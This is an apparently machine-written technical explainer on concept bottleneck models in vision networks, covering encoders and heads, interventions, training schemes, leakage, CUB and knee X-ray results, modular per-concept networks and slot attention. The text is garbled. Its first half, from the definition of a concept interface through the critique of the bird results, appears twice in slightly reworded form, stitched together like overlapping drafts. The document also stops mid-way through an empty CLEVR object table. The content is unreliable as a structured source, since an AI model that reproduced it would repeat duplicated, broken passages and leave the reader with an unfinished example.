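# Designing Concept-Based Interfaces Between the Modules of a Vision Model

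## What a concept interface is

A concept interface is a boundary inside a neural network where each value that crosses stands for a named human concept. In a network that identifies birds, one number at the boundary might stand for "red wing" and another for "curved beak", and the later layers predict the species from these numbers. A person can read the numbers, compare them with the photograph, and overwrite any that are wrong. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the concept scores that a model exposes to its user.

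Most of the evidence about such boundaries comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), networks whose final stage receives only concept values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts concept-based designs among the networks that produce an explanation and a prediction in the same pass. Post-hoc methods instead use a separate tool to try to explain an already trained network.

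### Modules and activation vectors

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers $h$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a vector $b$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, so that $h_{i+1} = \sigma(W_{i+1}h_i + b_{i+1})$. A module is any series of consecutive layers that an engineer treats as one unit. The vector passed from one module to the next is an intermediate representation, and its entries, one per neuron, are activations. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels, but it does not reward a neuron for representing something a person could name.

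Some neurons represent a single concept. *Concept-Based Interpretable Deep Learning* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2025) shows one that seems to respond to snouts, but it also shows neurons that respond to several different concepts, which researchers call polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This is unfortunate, because one would hope to find high-level features, such as a floppy ear, in those layers.

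One proposed cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons hold three colours. Red gets the vector $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. An activation of $-1/2$ on the first neuron fits both green and blue, so telling them apart requires looking at both neurons. In a layer with hundreds of neurons and far more features, single activations can't be used to identify features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, so there may be other causes, but the vector is equally hard to read either way.

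A concept interface avoids the problem by fixing in advance what each position in the vector stands for. The concepts are the terms that experts in a domain use to explain things to each other, such as wing colour, beak length or tail shape for birds.

### An encoder, a head and a traffic sign

The boundary splits the network into two modules. The encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each named concept, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The head $f$ turns those numbers into the task output, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The whole network is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where the hats distinguish predictions from the true values $c$ and $y$. Each entry of $\hat{c}$ is a concept score, which people usually read as the probability that the concept is present.

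Take a network that reads traffic signs, with three yes/no concepts and three classes.

| Class | Octagonal | Red | Has digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A very simple head is enough here. The score for "stop" is the octagonal score, the score for "speed limit" is the digits score, and the score for "no entry" is 1 minus the sum of those two scores. The head predicts the class with the highest score.

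Suppose the encoder receives a clean photograph of a stop sign and returns the concept scores (0.96, 0.99, 0.03). The head computes class scores of 0.96 for stop, 0.03 for speed limit and 0.01 for no entry, so the output is "stop". Now suppose snow covers the upper corners of the sign and the encoder returns (0.20, 0.98, 0.05). The class scores become 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, so the output is "no entry". A person who looks at the concept scores can see that the octagonal score is wrong, because the sign plainly has eight sides. When she sets that score to 1, the head recomputes the class scores as 1.00, 0.05 and −0.05, and the output returns to "stop".

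An intervention overwrites a concept representation, usually with its true value, and recomputes the output. It changes a value inside the model and nothing in the world, so the concept need not cause the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but if it predicts its severity well, correcting a wrong "swelling" score can still improve the predicted grade.

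### The concept bottleneck model

The idea of predicting attributes first and the label second is older than the current generation of networks. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained yes/no classifiers for describable aspects of a face and used their outputs to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) put a layer of 85 semantic attributes between animal pictures and animal classes. A table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal linked the attributes to the classes, so the system could recognise classes for which it had no training images. Networks trained end to end from pixels to label soon became more accurate than these systems, and attribute prediction remained in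 use mainly where there were few or no training examples.

Koh and colleagues revived it with a method that applies to almost any network. They resize a layer to $k$ neurons, one per concept, and add a concept loss $L_C$ to the task loss $L_Y$. The task loss measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. The concept loss measures how far each concept score is from the concept's true value, so somebody has to label the concepts in the images, but only for training. Their paper compares three ways of training the two modules.

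In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, while the head learns separately to predict labels from the *true* concepts. When the model is used, the head instead receives the encoder's predictions, which are noisier than the concepts it was trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as one reason independently trained models are less accurate. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the encoder first, freezing it, and then training the head on the encoder's actual scores.

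Joint training fits both modules at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $i$ runs over images, $j$ over concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the task. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network that happens to have a narrow layer. As it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

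Joint training pushes the encoder to shift the concept scores towards whatever helps predict the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this with models whose concept layer had only one concept. The independent and sequential models predicted the target about as well as a head that received the concept's true value. The joint model had picked up useful information beyond the concept itself, a problem known as leakage.

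### The X-ray and bird results

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first uses 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), and the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists assessed for each knee.

The second task is bird identification on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which became the usual test bed for CBMs. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 binary attributes. A single crowdworker without birding expertise annotated each image, and the labels are noisy because one worker might call a belly red while another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings.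 They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112.

| Training | X-ray grade (RMSE) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

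RMSE is root mean square error, and lower is better in every column. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network. On birds, the bottleneck increased error by about 2 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists this kind of accuracy gap among the main problems of CBMs, although many recent models take their concept names from a language model and need no human annotators.

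The entries marked "probe" come from a test of whether an ordinary end-to-end network already contains the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict each concept from the network's activations. On birds, the probes made nearly three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models did. Even if a probe found a combination of neurons that predicts "bone spur" well, it would not show how to change that concept inside the network without changing anything else.

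To test interventions, the experimenters simulated an expert by taking the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when the simulated expert corrected all ten concepts and worst, by a small margin, when the expert corrected none, as expected from a head trained only on true values. But in a joint model with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, using the true concept values slightly increased the error.

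Interventions also improved accuracy on birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The heads of the sequential and joint bird models took logits as input, the raw numbers that a sigmoid function converts to probabilities. A logit has no obvious "true" value, so the experimenters substituted the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training. Passing probabilities to the head instead made the joint model respond better to correction, but raised its error without correction from 19.9% to 22.4%. Designers can also pass concepts between modules in many other forms. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never misidentifies an attribute and all birds of a species share the same attributes.

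### Measuring information at the boundary

We can use information theory to define precisely how much a concept contributes towards the label. The entropy of the label, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is the average uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the three traffic signs are equally common, the entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits.

Suppose we learn whether the sign is octagonal. One time in three it is, and then the sign must be a stop sign and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three it is not, and then speed limit and no entry are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. On average 2/3 of a bit remains, and this is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \text{octagonal})$. The difference between the uncertainty before and after is the mutual information between concept and label:

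$$I(Y; \text{octagonal}) = 1.585 - 0.667 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

"Red" has a mutual information of zero with the label, since all three signs are red.

Conditional mutual information measures how much a second concept adds for someone who already knows the first. Once we know whether the sign is octagonal, 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the class remain. Knowing whether it has digits removes all of it, so $I(Y; \text{digits} \mid \text{octagonal}) = 0.667 - 0 = 0.667$ bits. On its own, "has digits" provides 0.918 bits, the same as "octagonal", but about a quarter of a bit of that information is shared between them. The two contributions, 0.918 and 0.667, add up to the full 1.585 bits, so the two concepts together determine the class. A concept set is called complete if its true values carry all the information about the label that the image carries.

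*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the same quantity to define leakage as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that the predicted scores provide about the label once the true concept values are known.

### What to ask of an interface

A concept interface has three requirements: the output should be accurate, the concepts should be accurate, and the head should use the concepts as a person reading their names would expect. The third is harder to measure than the other two. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes similar aims, which it calls predictability, interpretability and intervenability, and reports that the CBMs of its day struggled to meet them.

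High task and concept accuracy do not guarantee that a concept interface meets its other requirements. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of the X-ray models with a single linear layer, both accuracies stayed about the same, but interventions became less effective for reasons they could not explain. Tapli and colleagues gave CBMs random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, as concepts. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their encoder and head were both linear, and two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so the choice of concepts made almost no difference to the output.

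The bird results also look less convincing now. Saralajew and colleagues point out that majority voting gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder that recognises the species can get every concept right without any evidence from the wing or the beak. They found that these labels matched what annotators had recorded for each image in only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that followed the visible evidence should therefore score near 82%. Koh's encoders scored about 97%, and I think the most likely explanation is that they had partly learned to recognise species and fill in the usual attributes.

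## What a concept interface is

A concept interface is a boundary inside a neural network where every value that crosses it stands for a named human concept. In a network that identifies birds, one number at the boundary might stand for "red wing" and another for "curved beak", and the layers after the boundary predict the species from these numbers. A person can read the numbers, compare them with the photograph, and overwrite any that are wrong. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) uses the term for the concept scores that a model exposes to its user.

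Most of the evidence about such boundaries comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), networks whose final stage is supposed to receive only concept values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts concept-based designs among the networks that produce an explanation and a prediction in the same pass. In post-hoc methods, a separate tool tries to explain an already trained network.

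### Modules and activation vectors

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector $h_i$ by a matrix of learned weights $W_{i+1}$, adds a vector $b_{i+1}$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, so that $h_{i+1} = \sigma(W_{i+1}h_i + b_{i+1})$. A module is one or more consecutive layers that an engineer treats as a unit. The vector one module passes to the next is an intermediate representation, and its entries, one per neuron, are activations. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels, but it doesn't encourage individual neurons to represent things a person could name.

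*Concept-Based Interpretable Deep Learning* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2025) shows one neuron that seems to respond to snouts and others that respond to several different concepts. Researchers call the latter polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons become more common in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This is unfortunate because those layers are where one would hope to find high-level features, such as a floppy ear.

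One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example. Two neurons can hold three colours if red gets the vector $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. An activation of $-1/2$ on the first neuron then fits both green and blue, so one has to look at both neurons to tell which it is. In a layer with hundreds of neurons and far more features, one cannot read the features off single activations. Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that they do not by themselves prove superposition, but the vector is equally hard to read either way.

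A concept interface avoids the problem by fixing in advance what each position in the vector stands for. The concepts are terms that experts in a domain use to explain things to each other, such as wing colour, beak length or tail shape for birds.

### An encoder, a head and a traffic sign

The boundary divides the network into two modules. The encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ numbers, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, one for each named concept. The head $f$ turns those numbers into the task output, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The whole network is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where the hats distinguish predictions from the true values $c$ and $y$. Each entry of $\hat{c}$ is a concept score, which people usually read as the probability that the concept is present.

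Take a network that reads traffic signs, with three yes/no concepts and three classes.

| Class | Octagonal | Red | Has digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A very simple head is enough here. It sets the score for "stop" to the octagonal score, the score for "speed limit" to the digits score, and the score for "no entry" to 1 minus the sum of those two scores. It then outputs the class with the highest score.

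Given a clean photograph of a stop sign, the encoder returns (0.96, 0.99, 0.03). The head computes 0.96 for stop, 0.03 for speed limit and 0.01 for no entry, so the output is "stop". If snow covers the upper corners of the sign, the encoder returns (0.20, 0.98, 0.05). The class scores become 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, so the output is "no entry". A person looking at the three concept scores can see that the octagonal score is wrong, because the sign plainly has eight sides. She sets that score to 1, the head recomputes the class scores as 1.00, 0.05 and −0.05, and the output returns to "stop".

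An intervention means overwriting a concept representation, usually with its true value, and recomputing the output. It changes a value inside the model and nothing in the world, so the concept need not cause the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but if it predicts its severity well, correcting a wrong "swelling" score can still improve the predicted grade.

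### The concept bottleneck model

Predicting attributes first and the label second is older than the current generation of networks. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained yes/no classifiers for describable aspects of a face and used their outputs to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put a layer of 85 semantic attributes between animal pictures and animal classes. They linked the attributes to the classes with a table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal, so the system could recognise classes for which it had no training images. Networks trained end to end, from pixels to label, soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and the attribute-based approach survived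 mainly in settings with few or no training examples.

Koh and colleagues revived it with a method that applies to almost any network. They resize a layer to $k$ neurons, one for each concept, and add a concept loss $L_C$ to the task loss $L_Y$. The task loss measures how far the predicted label is from the true one, and the concept loss measures how far each concept score is from the concept's true value. The training images therefore need concept labels, but images seen after training do not. They compare three ways of training the two modules.

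In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, while the head learns separately to predict labels from the true concepts. Once the model is in use, the head receives the encoder's predictions, which are noisier than the true concepts it learned from. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes both this mismatch and the lower accuracy of independent training. Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the encoder first, freezing it, and then training the head on the encoder's scores.

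Joint training fits both modules at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $i$ runs over images, $j$ over concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the task. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network that happens to have a narrow layer. As it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

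Joint training pushes the concept scores towards whatever helps predict the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this on models with a single concept in the concept layer. The independent and sequential models predicted the target about as well as a head that received the concept's true value. The joint model had learned useful information beyond the concept itself, a problem known as leakage.

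### The X-ray and bird results

Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays and bird images. The X-ray data, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, include 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, and the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, that radiologists assessed for each knee.

The bird data are Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which became the usual test bed for CBMs. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 binary attributes. A single crowdworker without birding expertise annotated each image, and the labels are noisy because one worker may call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having them. They then kept only the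 112 attributes present in at least 10 species.

| Training | X-ray grade (RMSE) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

RMSE is root mean square error, and lower is better in every column. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network. On birds, the bottleneck raised error by about 2 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. But when the experimenters pasted the birds onto new backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in the test, the bottleneck models got between 48% and 50%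 of species wrong, compared with 62.7% for the end-to-end network.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists an accuracy gap on ordinary test data among the main problems of CBMs, although many recent models take their concept names from a language model and need no human annotators.

The entries marked "probe" are from a test of whether an ordinary end-to-end network already contains the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover each concept from the network's activations. On birds, the probes made about three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models did. Even if a probe found a combination of neurons that predicts "bone spur", it would not show how to change that concept inside the network without changing anything else.

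To test interventions, the experimenters simulated an expert by reading the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best of the three when the simulated expert corrected all ten concepts and slightly worse than the others when it corrected none, as one would expect from a head trained only on true values. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01, using the true concept values slightly increased the error.

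Interventions also improved accuracy on birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The heads of the sequential and joint bird models take logits as input, the raw numbers that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. A logit has no obvious "true" value, so to correct an attribute, the experimenters set its logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values on the training data. A joint model that passed probabilities to its head responded better to correction, but its error without correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed logits. Designers can also pass concepts between modules in many other forms. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never misidentifies an attribute and all birds of a species share the same ones.

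### Measuring information at the boundary

Information theory gives an exact way to measure how much a concept contributes towards the label. The entropy of the label, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is the average uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the three traffic signs are equally common, the entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits.

Suppose we learn whether the sign is octagonal. One time in three it is, and then it must be a stop sign and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three it is not, and then speed limit and no entry are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. On average 2/3 of a bit remains, and this is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \text{octagonal})$. The difference between the uncertainty before and after is the mutual information between concept and label:

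$$I(Y; \text{octagonal}) = 1.585 - 0.667 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

"Red" has a mutual information of zero with the label, since all three signs are red.

Conditional mutual information measures how much information a second concept adds once the first is known. Once we know whether the sign is octagonal, knowing whether it has digits removes all remaining uncertainty about the class, so $I(Y; \text{digits} \mid \text{octagonal}) = 0.667 - 0 = 0.667$ bits. Alone, "has digits" provides 0.918 bits, the same as "octagonal", so the two concepts share about a quarter of a bit. The contributions of 0.918 and 0.667 add up to the full 1.585 bits, so together the concepts determine the class. They are therefore a complete concept set, meaning that their true values carry all the information about the label that the image carries.

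*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage with the same quantity, $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, which is the information the predicted scores give about the label when the true concept values are already known.

### What to ask of an interface

A concept interface should produce accurate output and accurate concepts. The head should also use the concepts as a person reading their names would expect, which is harder to measure. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes similar aims, which it calls predictability, interpretability and intervenability, and reports that the CBMs of its time struggled to meet them.

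High accuracy on outputs and concepts does not guarantee the other properties of a concept interface. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of the X-ray models with a single linear layer, task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but interventions became less effective, for reasons they could not explain. Tapli and colleagues gave CBMs random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, as concepts. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their encoder and head were both linear, and two successive linear maps are equivalent to one, so the choice of concepts made almost no difference to the output.

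Later work also casts doubt on the bird results. Saralajew and colleagues point out that majority voting gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder that can recognise the species can get every concept right without any evidence from the wing or the beak. They found that these labels matched what annotators had recorded for each image on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that followed the visible evidence should therefore score near 82%. Koh's encoders scored about 97%, most likely because they had partly learned to recognise species and fill in the usual attributes.

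Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the correct species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used CBMs is above 70%. This gap makes species accuracy on CUB weak evidence that a model relies on the concepts, although 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and yes/no labels omit degrees of evidence present in a photograph.

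Even the traffic-sign head, which makes no mistakes on true concept values, does not behave as a person would expect. Its formula leaves out "red" because all the signs it has to tell apart are red. A driver who learned that an octagonal sign was blue would doubt that it was a stop sign, but setting the red score to 0 does not change the head's output.

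## Choosing where the interface goes and what crosses it

Koh and colleagues' models have a single boundary, just before the final classifier, and pass one vector of concept scores across it for each image. A designer could also put the boundary earlier, use more than one, give every concept its own module, or pass a description of the scene to a separate reasoning program. The choice depends largely on whether the task concerns the whole image or particular objects in it, and on which intermediate results people will need to check.

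### Early and late boundaries

With a late boundary, the encoder does nearly all the computation. Few values cross the boundary, they can stand for concepts as abstract as "bone spur", and the head can be a single linear layer. But what happens inside the encoder stays hidden. A doctor can see that "bone spur" scored 0.9, but not which part of the X-ray produced the score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used post-hoc tools to trace concepts back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that training a representation to predict its concept does not prevent leakage, in which the representation also encodes information beyond that concept.

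An early boundary leaves less hidden in the encoder, but it limits what the concepts can be. *FaCT* (2025) extracted concepts from different depths of DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network. The early layers mostly produced simple concepts, such as red dots, curves and tiles. The late layers produced baby faces and shorelines, as well as some simple concepts, such as red surfaces.

An early boundary also has to pass too many values. For a standard 224-pixel image, the first block of DenseNet-121 outputs 256 maps of 56 × 56 values, or about 800,000, while the final classifier takes only 1,024. Even with only 100 named concepts, a boundary after the first block would pass 313,600 values, because each concept needs a value at every location. That is too many to check by hand, and the head would still contain all the layers that combine simple shapes such as curves into objects such as birds.

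Losch and colleagues tried an intermediate position in 2019 with "semantic bottlenecks". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the method as linearly transforming the output of one layer of a trained network so that each filter stands for one predefined concept, then retraining the later layers. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, 2020) reports that the bottleneck reduced accuracy very little at segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, but left a highly non-linear head that is difficult to study. A linear head is easier to study, but then each concept contributes the same amount whatever other concepts are present. Marcos's model first combines attributes into small groups that describe broader concepts, then predicts the output from the strongest groups.

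### Boundaries at several depths

A network can also have both an early and a late boundary. *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model, which judges whether a fetal ultrasound scan shows a "standard plane", a view that meets the quality criteria for measurement. The first network outlines anatomical structures. The second predicts 27 properties from them, such as whether the view is symmetric or how clearly a structure shows, scored from 0 to 10. The third assigns one of eight classes, standard or non-standard for each of four anatomies. A sonographer who disagrees with an outline can redraw it, and the model will recompute the properties and the class. She can also correct a property directly.

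The first boundary lets through more than outlines. The second network needs texture, which an outline lacks, so Lin and colleagues pass

$$\bar{s}_i = p(s_i \mid x) \odot x,$$

where $p(s_i \mid x)$ gives the probability that each pixel belongs to structure $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. The second network therefore receives faded cut-outs of the original scan, and these contain a great deal of information that has no name. Wherever the probability outside the structure is slightly above zero, some of the background gets through as well.

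Lin and colleagues trained all three networks independently. On 2,666 images, they report better predictions than equivalent models without concepts, and further gains from interventions. However, an expert had to outline the relevant structures as well as label the properties.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) also has two concept layers, one general and one specific, but both take the same features as input, so they are at the same depth. The model does not compute the specific concepts from the general ones, so correcting a general concept does not change the specific ones.

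### One module per concept

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem et al., 2024) trains a separate network for each concept, rather than one encoder for all of them, and combines the results with an aggregator that acts as the head. The design is motivated by safety assurance for road vehicles, where engineers repeatedly look for faults and fix them. Retraining one large network to fix a fault can cause another, but a single module, such as the one for "curve left", can be retrained without changing the others.

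They tested the design on a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They annotated 43 concepts, covering colours, shapes, digits and symbols, and gave each class a fixed row of 0s and 1s showing which concepts it has. Before training any modules, they counted the concepts on which each pair of classes differs. In the three-sign example above, "stop" and "no entry" differ only in "octagonal", so one wrong score was enough to confuse them. In the German data, the yield sign differed from most other triangular signs by a single concept, so if a module missed the symbol on an ice warning, the model would output "yield".

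The yield sign's triangle points down and the other triangular signs point up, so Heidemann and colleagues split "triangular" into two concepts. This increased the difference between the yield sign and the others from one concept to three. When they flipped a few per cent of the concept values at random, accuracy on the yield sign fell much less than it had before the split.

Each of the resulting 44 concepts had its own ResNet-18, a small standard image network. Mean concept accuracy was 97.6%, and the lowest was 83.3%, for an arrow pointing to the bottom left. The simplest aggregator was the most accurate. It picks the class whose row of 0s and 1s is nearest to the concept scores, requires no training, and classified 97.66% of test images correctly. Decision trees and random forests scored between 96.1% and 97.0%.

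Heidemann and colleagues then retrained four weak modules with extra images from African, Arabic and Belgian datasets. Because the modules were separate, each needed labels only for its own concepts, whereas a shared encoder would have needed labels for all 44 concepts on those images. Accuracy on the "attention" symbol rose from 91.1% to 95.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 97.83%. The other three modules also improved on average, but their gains were small enough that variation between training runs might explain them.

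Without a reported result for an ordinary end-to-end network, it's unclear how much accuracy the modular design loses. It certainly requires more computation, because all 44 ResNet-18s must run on every image. Each has about 11 million weights, for a total of almost 500 million.

Separate modules can also rely on the same evidence. The stop sign is the only octagonal sign in the German data and the only one with the word "stop" on it, so the modules for these two concepts train on identical labels. The "octagonal" module could learn to detect the word instead of the shape.

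### The form of the message

A vector for the whole image suits traffic signs because each photograph shows one sign. It works less well when a scene contains several objects. A picture of a blue cylinder and a red cube has the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), as a picture of a red cylinder and a blue cube, because "red", "blue", "cylinder" and "cube" are present in both. No head could distinguish the two pictures from that vector. Combined concepts such as "blue cylinder" would help, but eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials already give 96 full combinations, before counting any relations between objects.

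Other kinds of message keep track of which property belongs where:

| Message | A blue cylinder to the left of a red cube |
|---|---|
| Whole-image vector | red 1, blue 1, cylinder 1, cube 1 |
| Spatial maps | "blue" and "cylinder" high on the left; "red" and "cube" high on the right |
| Object table | object 1: blue, cylinder, left; object 2: red, cube, right |
| Text | "A blue cylinder stands to the left of a red cube." |
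| Program variables | one box around the cylinder, one around the cube, and the result of comparing their positions |

*Show and Tell* (2025) produces spatial maps with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear function at every location. This takes no more parameters than the usual layer for a whole-image vector, and it works with both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. A person can see from the maps where the model found "red", but not whether two neighbouring red areas belong to the same object. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) had earlier proposed text as the interface, with natural language expressing everything the model passes on about the image.

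To build an object table, the encoder has to group features by object. A common method is slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for parts of the image. For slot $c$ and image patch $l$, the attention weight is

$$A_{c,l} = \frac{\exp(q_c \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(q_{c'} \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_c$ is a vector computed from the slot, $k_l$ is one computed from the patch, and $d$ is their length. The weights for each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a patch that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. Each slot then updates itself with a weighted average of its patches, and the process repeats.

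*Concept-Centric Transformers*, by Hong, Park and Pavlic, uses slots for concepts instead of objects. Its module replaces the classifier of an existing network and scores class $i$ as $\sum_c \gamma_c \beta_{ci}$, where $\gamma_c$ is the average attention on slot $c$ and $\beta_{ci}$ is what that slot contributes to the class. Hong and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because this sum is linear. But the model computes $\beta_{ci}$ from slots that change with the image, so the same amount of attention on a slot can support different classes in different images, which makes the module harder to predict than a linear head with fixed weights.

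The first test used CIFAR100, where 100 fine classes such as "boy" and "shark" served as concepts for 20 broad classes such as "people". The model predicted the broad class correctly for 93.0% of images, compared with 86.2% for the same network without slots. The concept with the most attention was correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for an earlier concept transformer. The earlier model sometimes used the concept "baby" to classify a picture of a boy as "people".

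On CUB, the best version identified 91.2% of birds correctly. This score is hard to compare with those of other models, because most of their scores come from other papers and the underlying networks differ. The same version scored 90.9% when trained without any concept labels. Slots trained that way have no names until a person looks at what activates them, so the high accuracy is very little evidence that a name fits.

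### One question through an object table

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, and a standard test for systems that separate perception from reasoning. Suppose the question is whether a blue cylinder stands to the left of a red object, and the perception module produces this table:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
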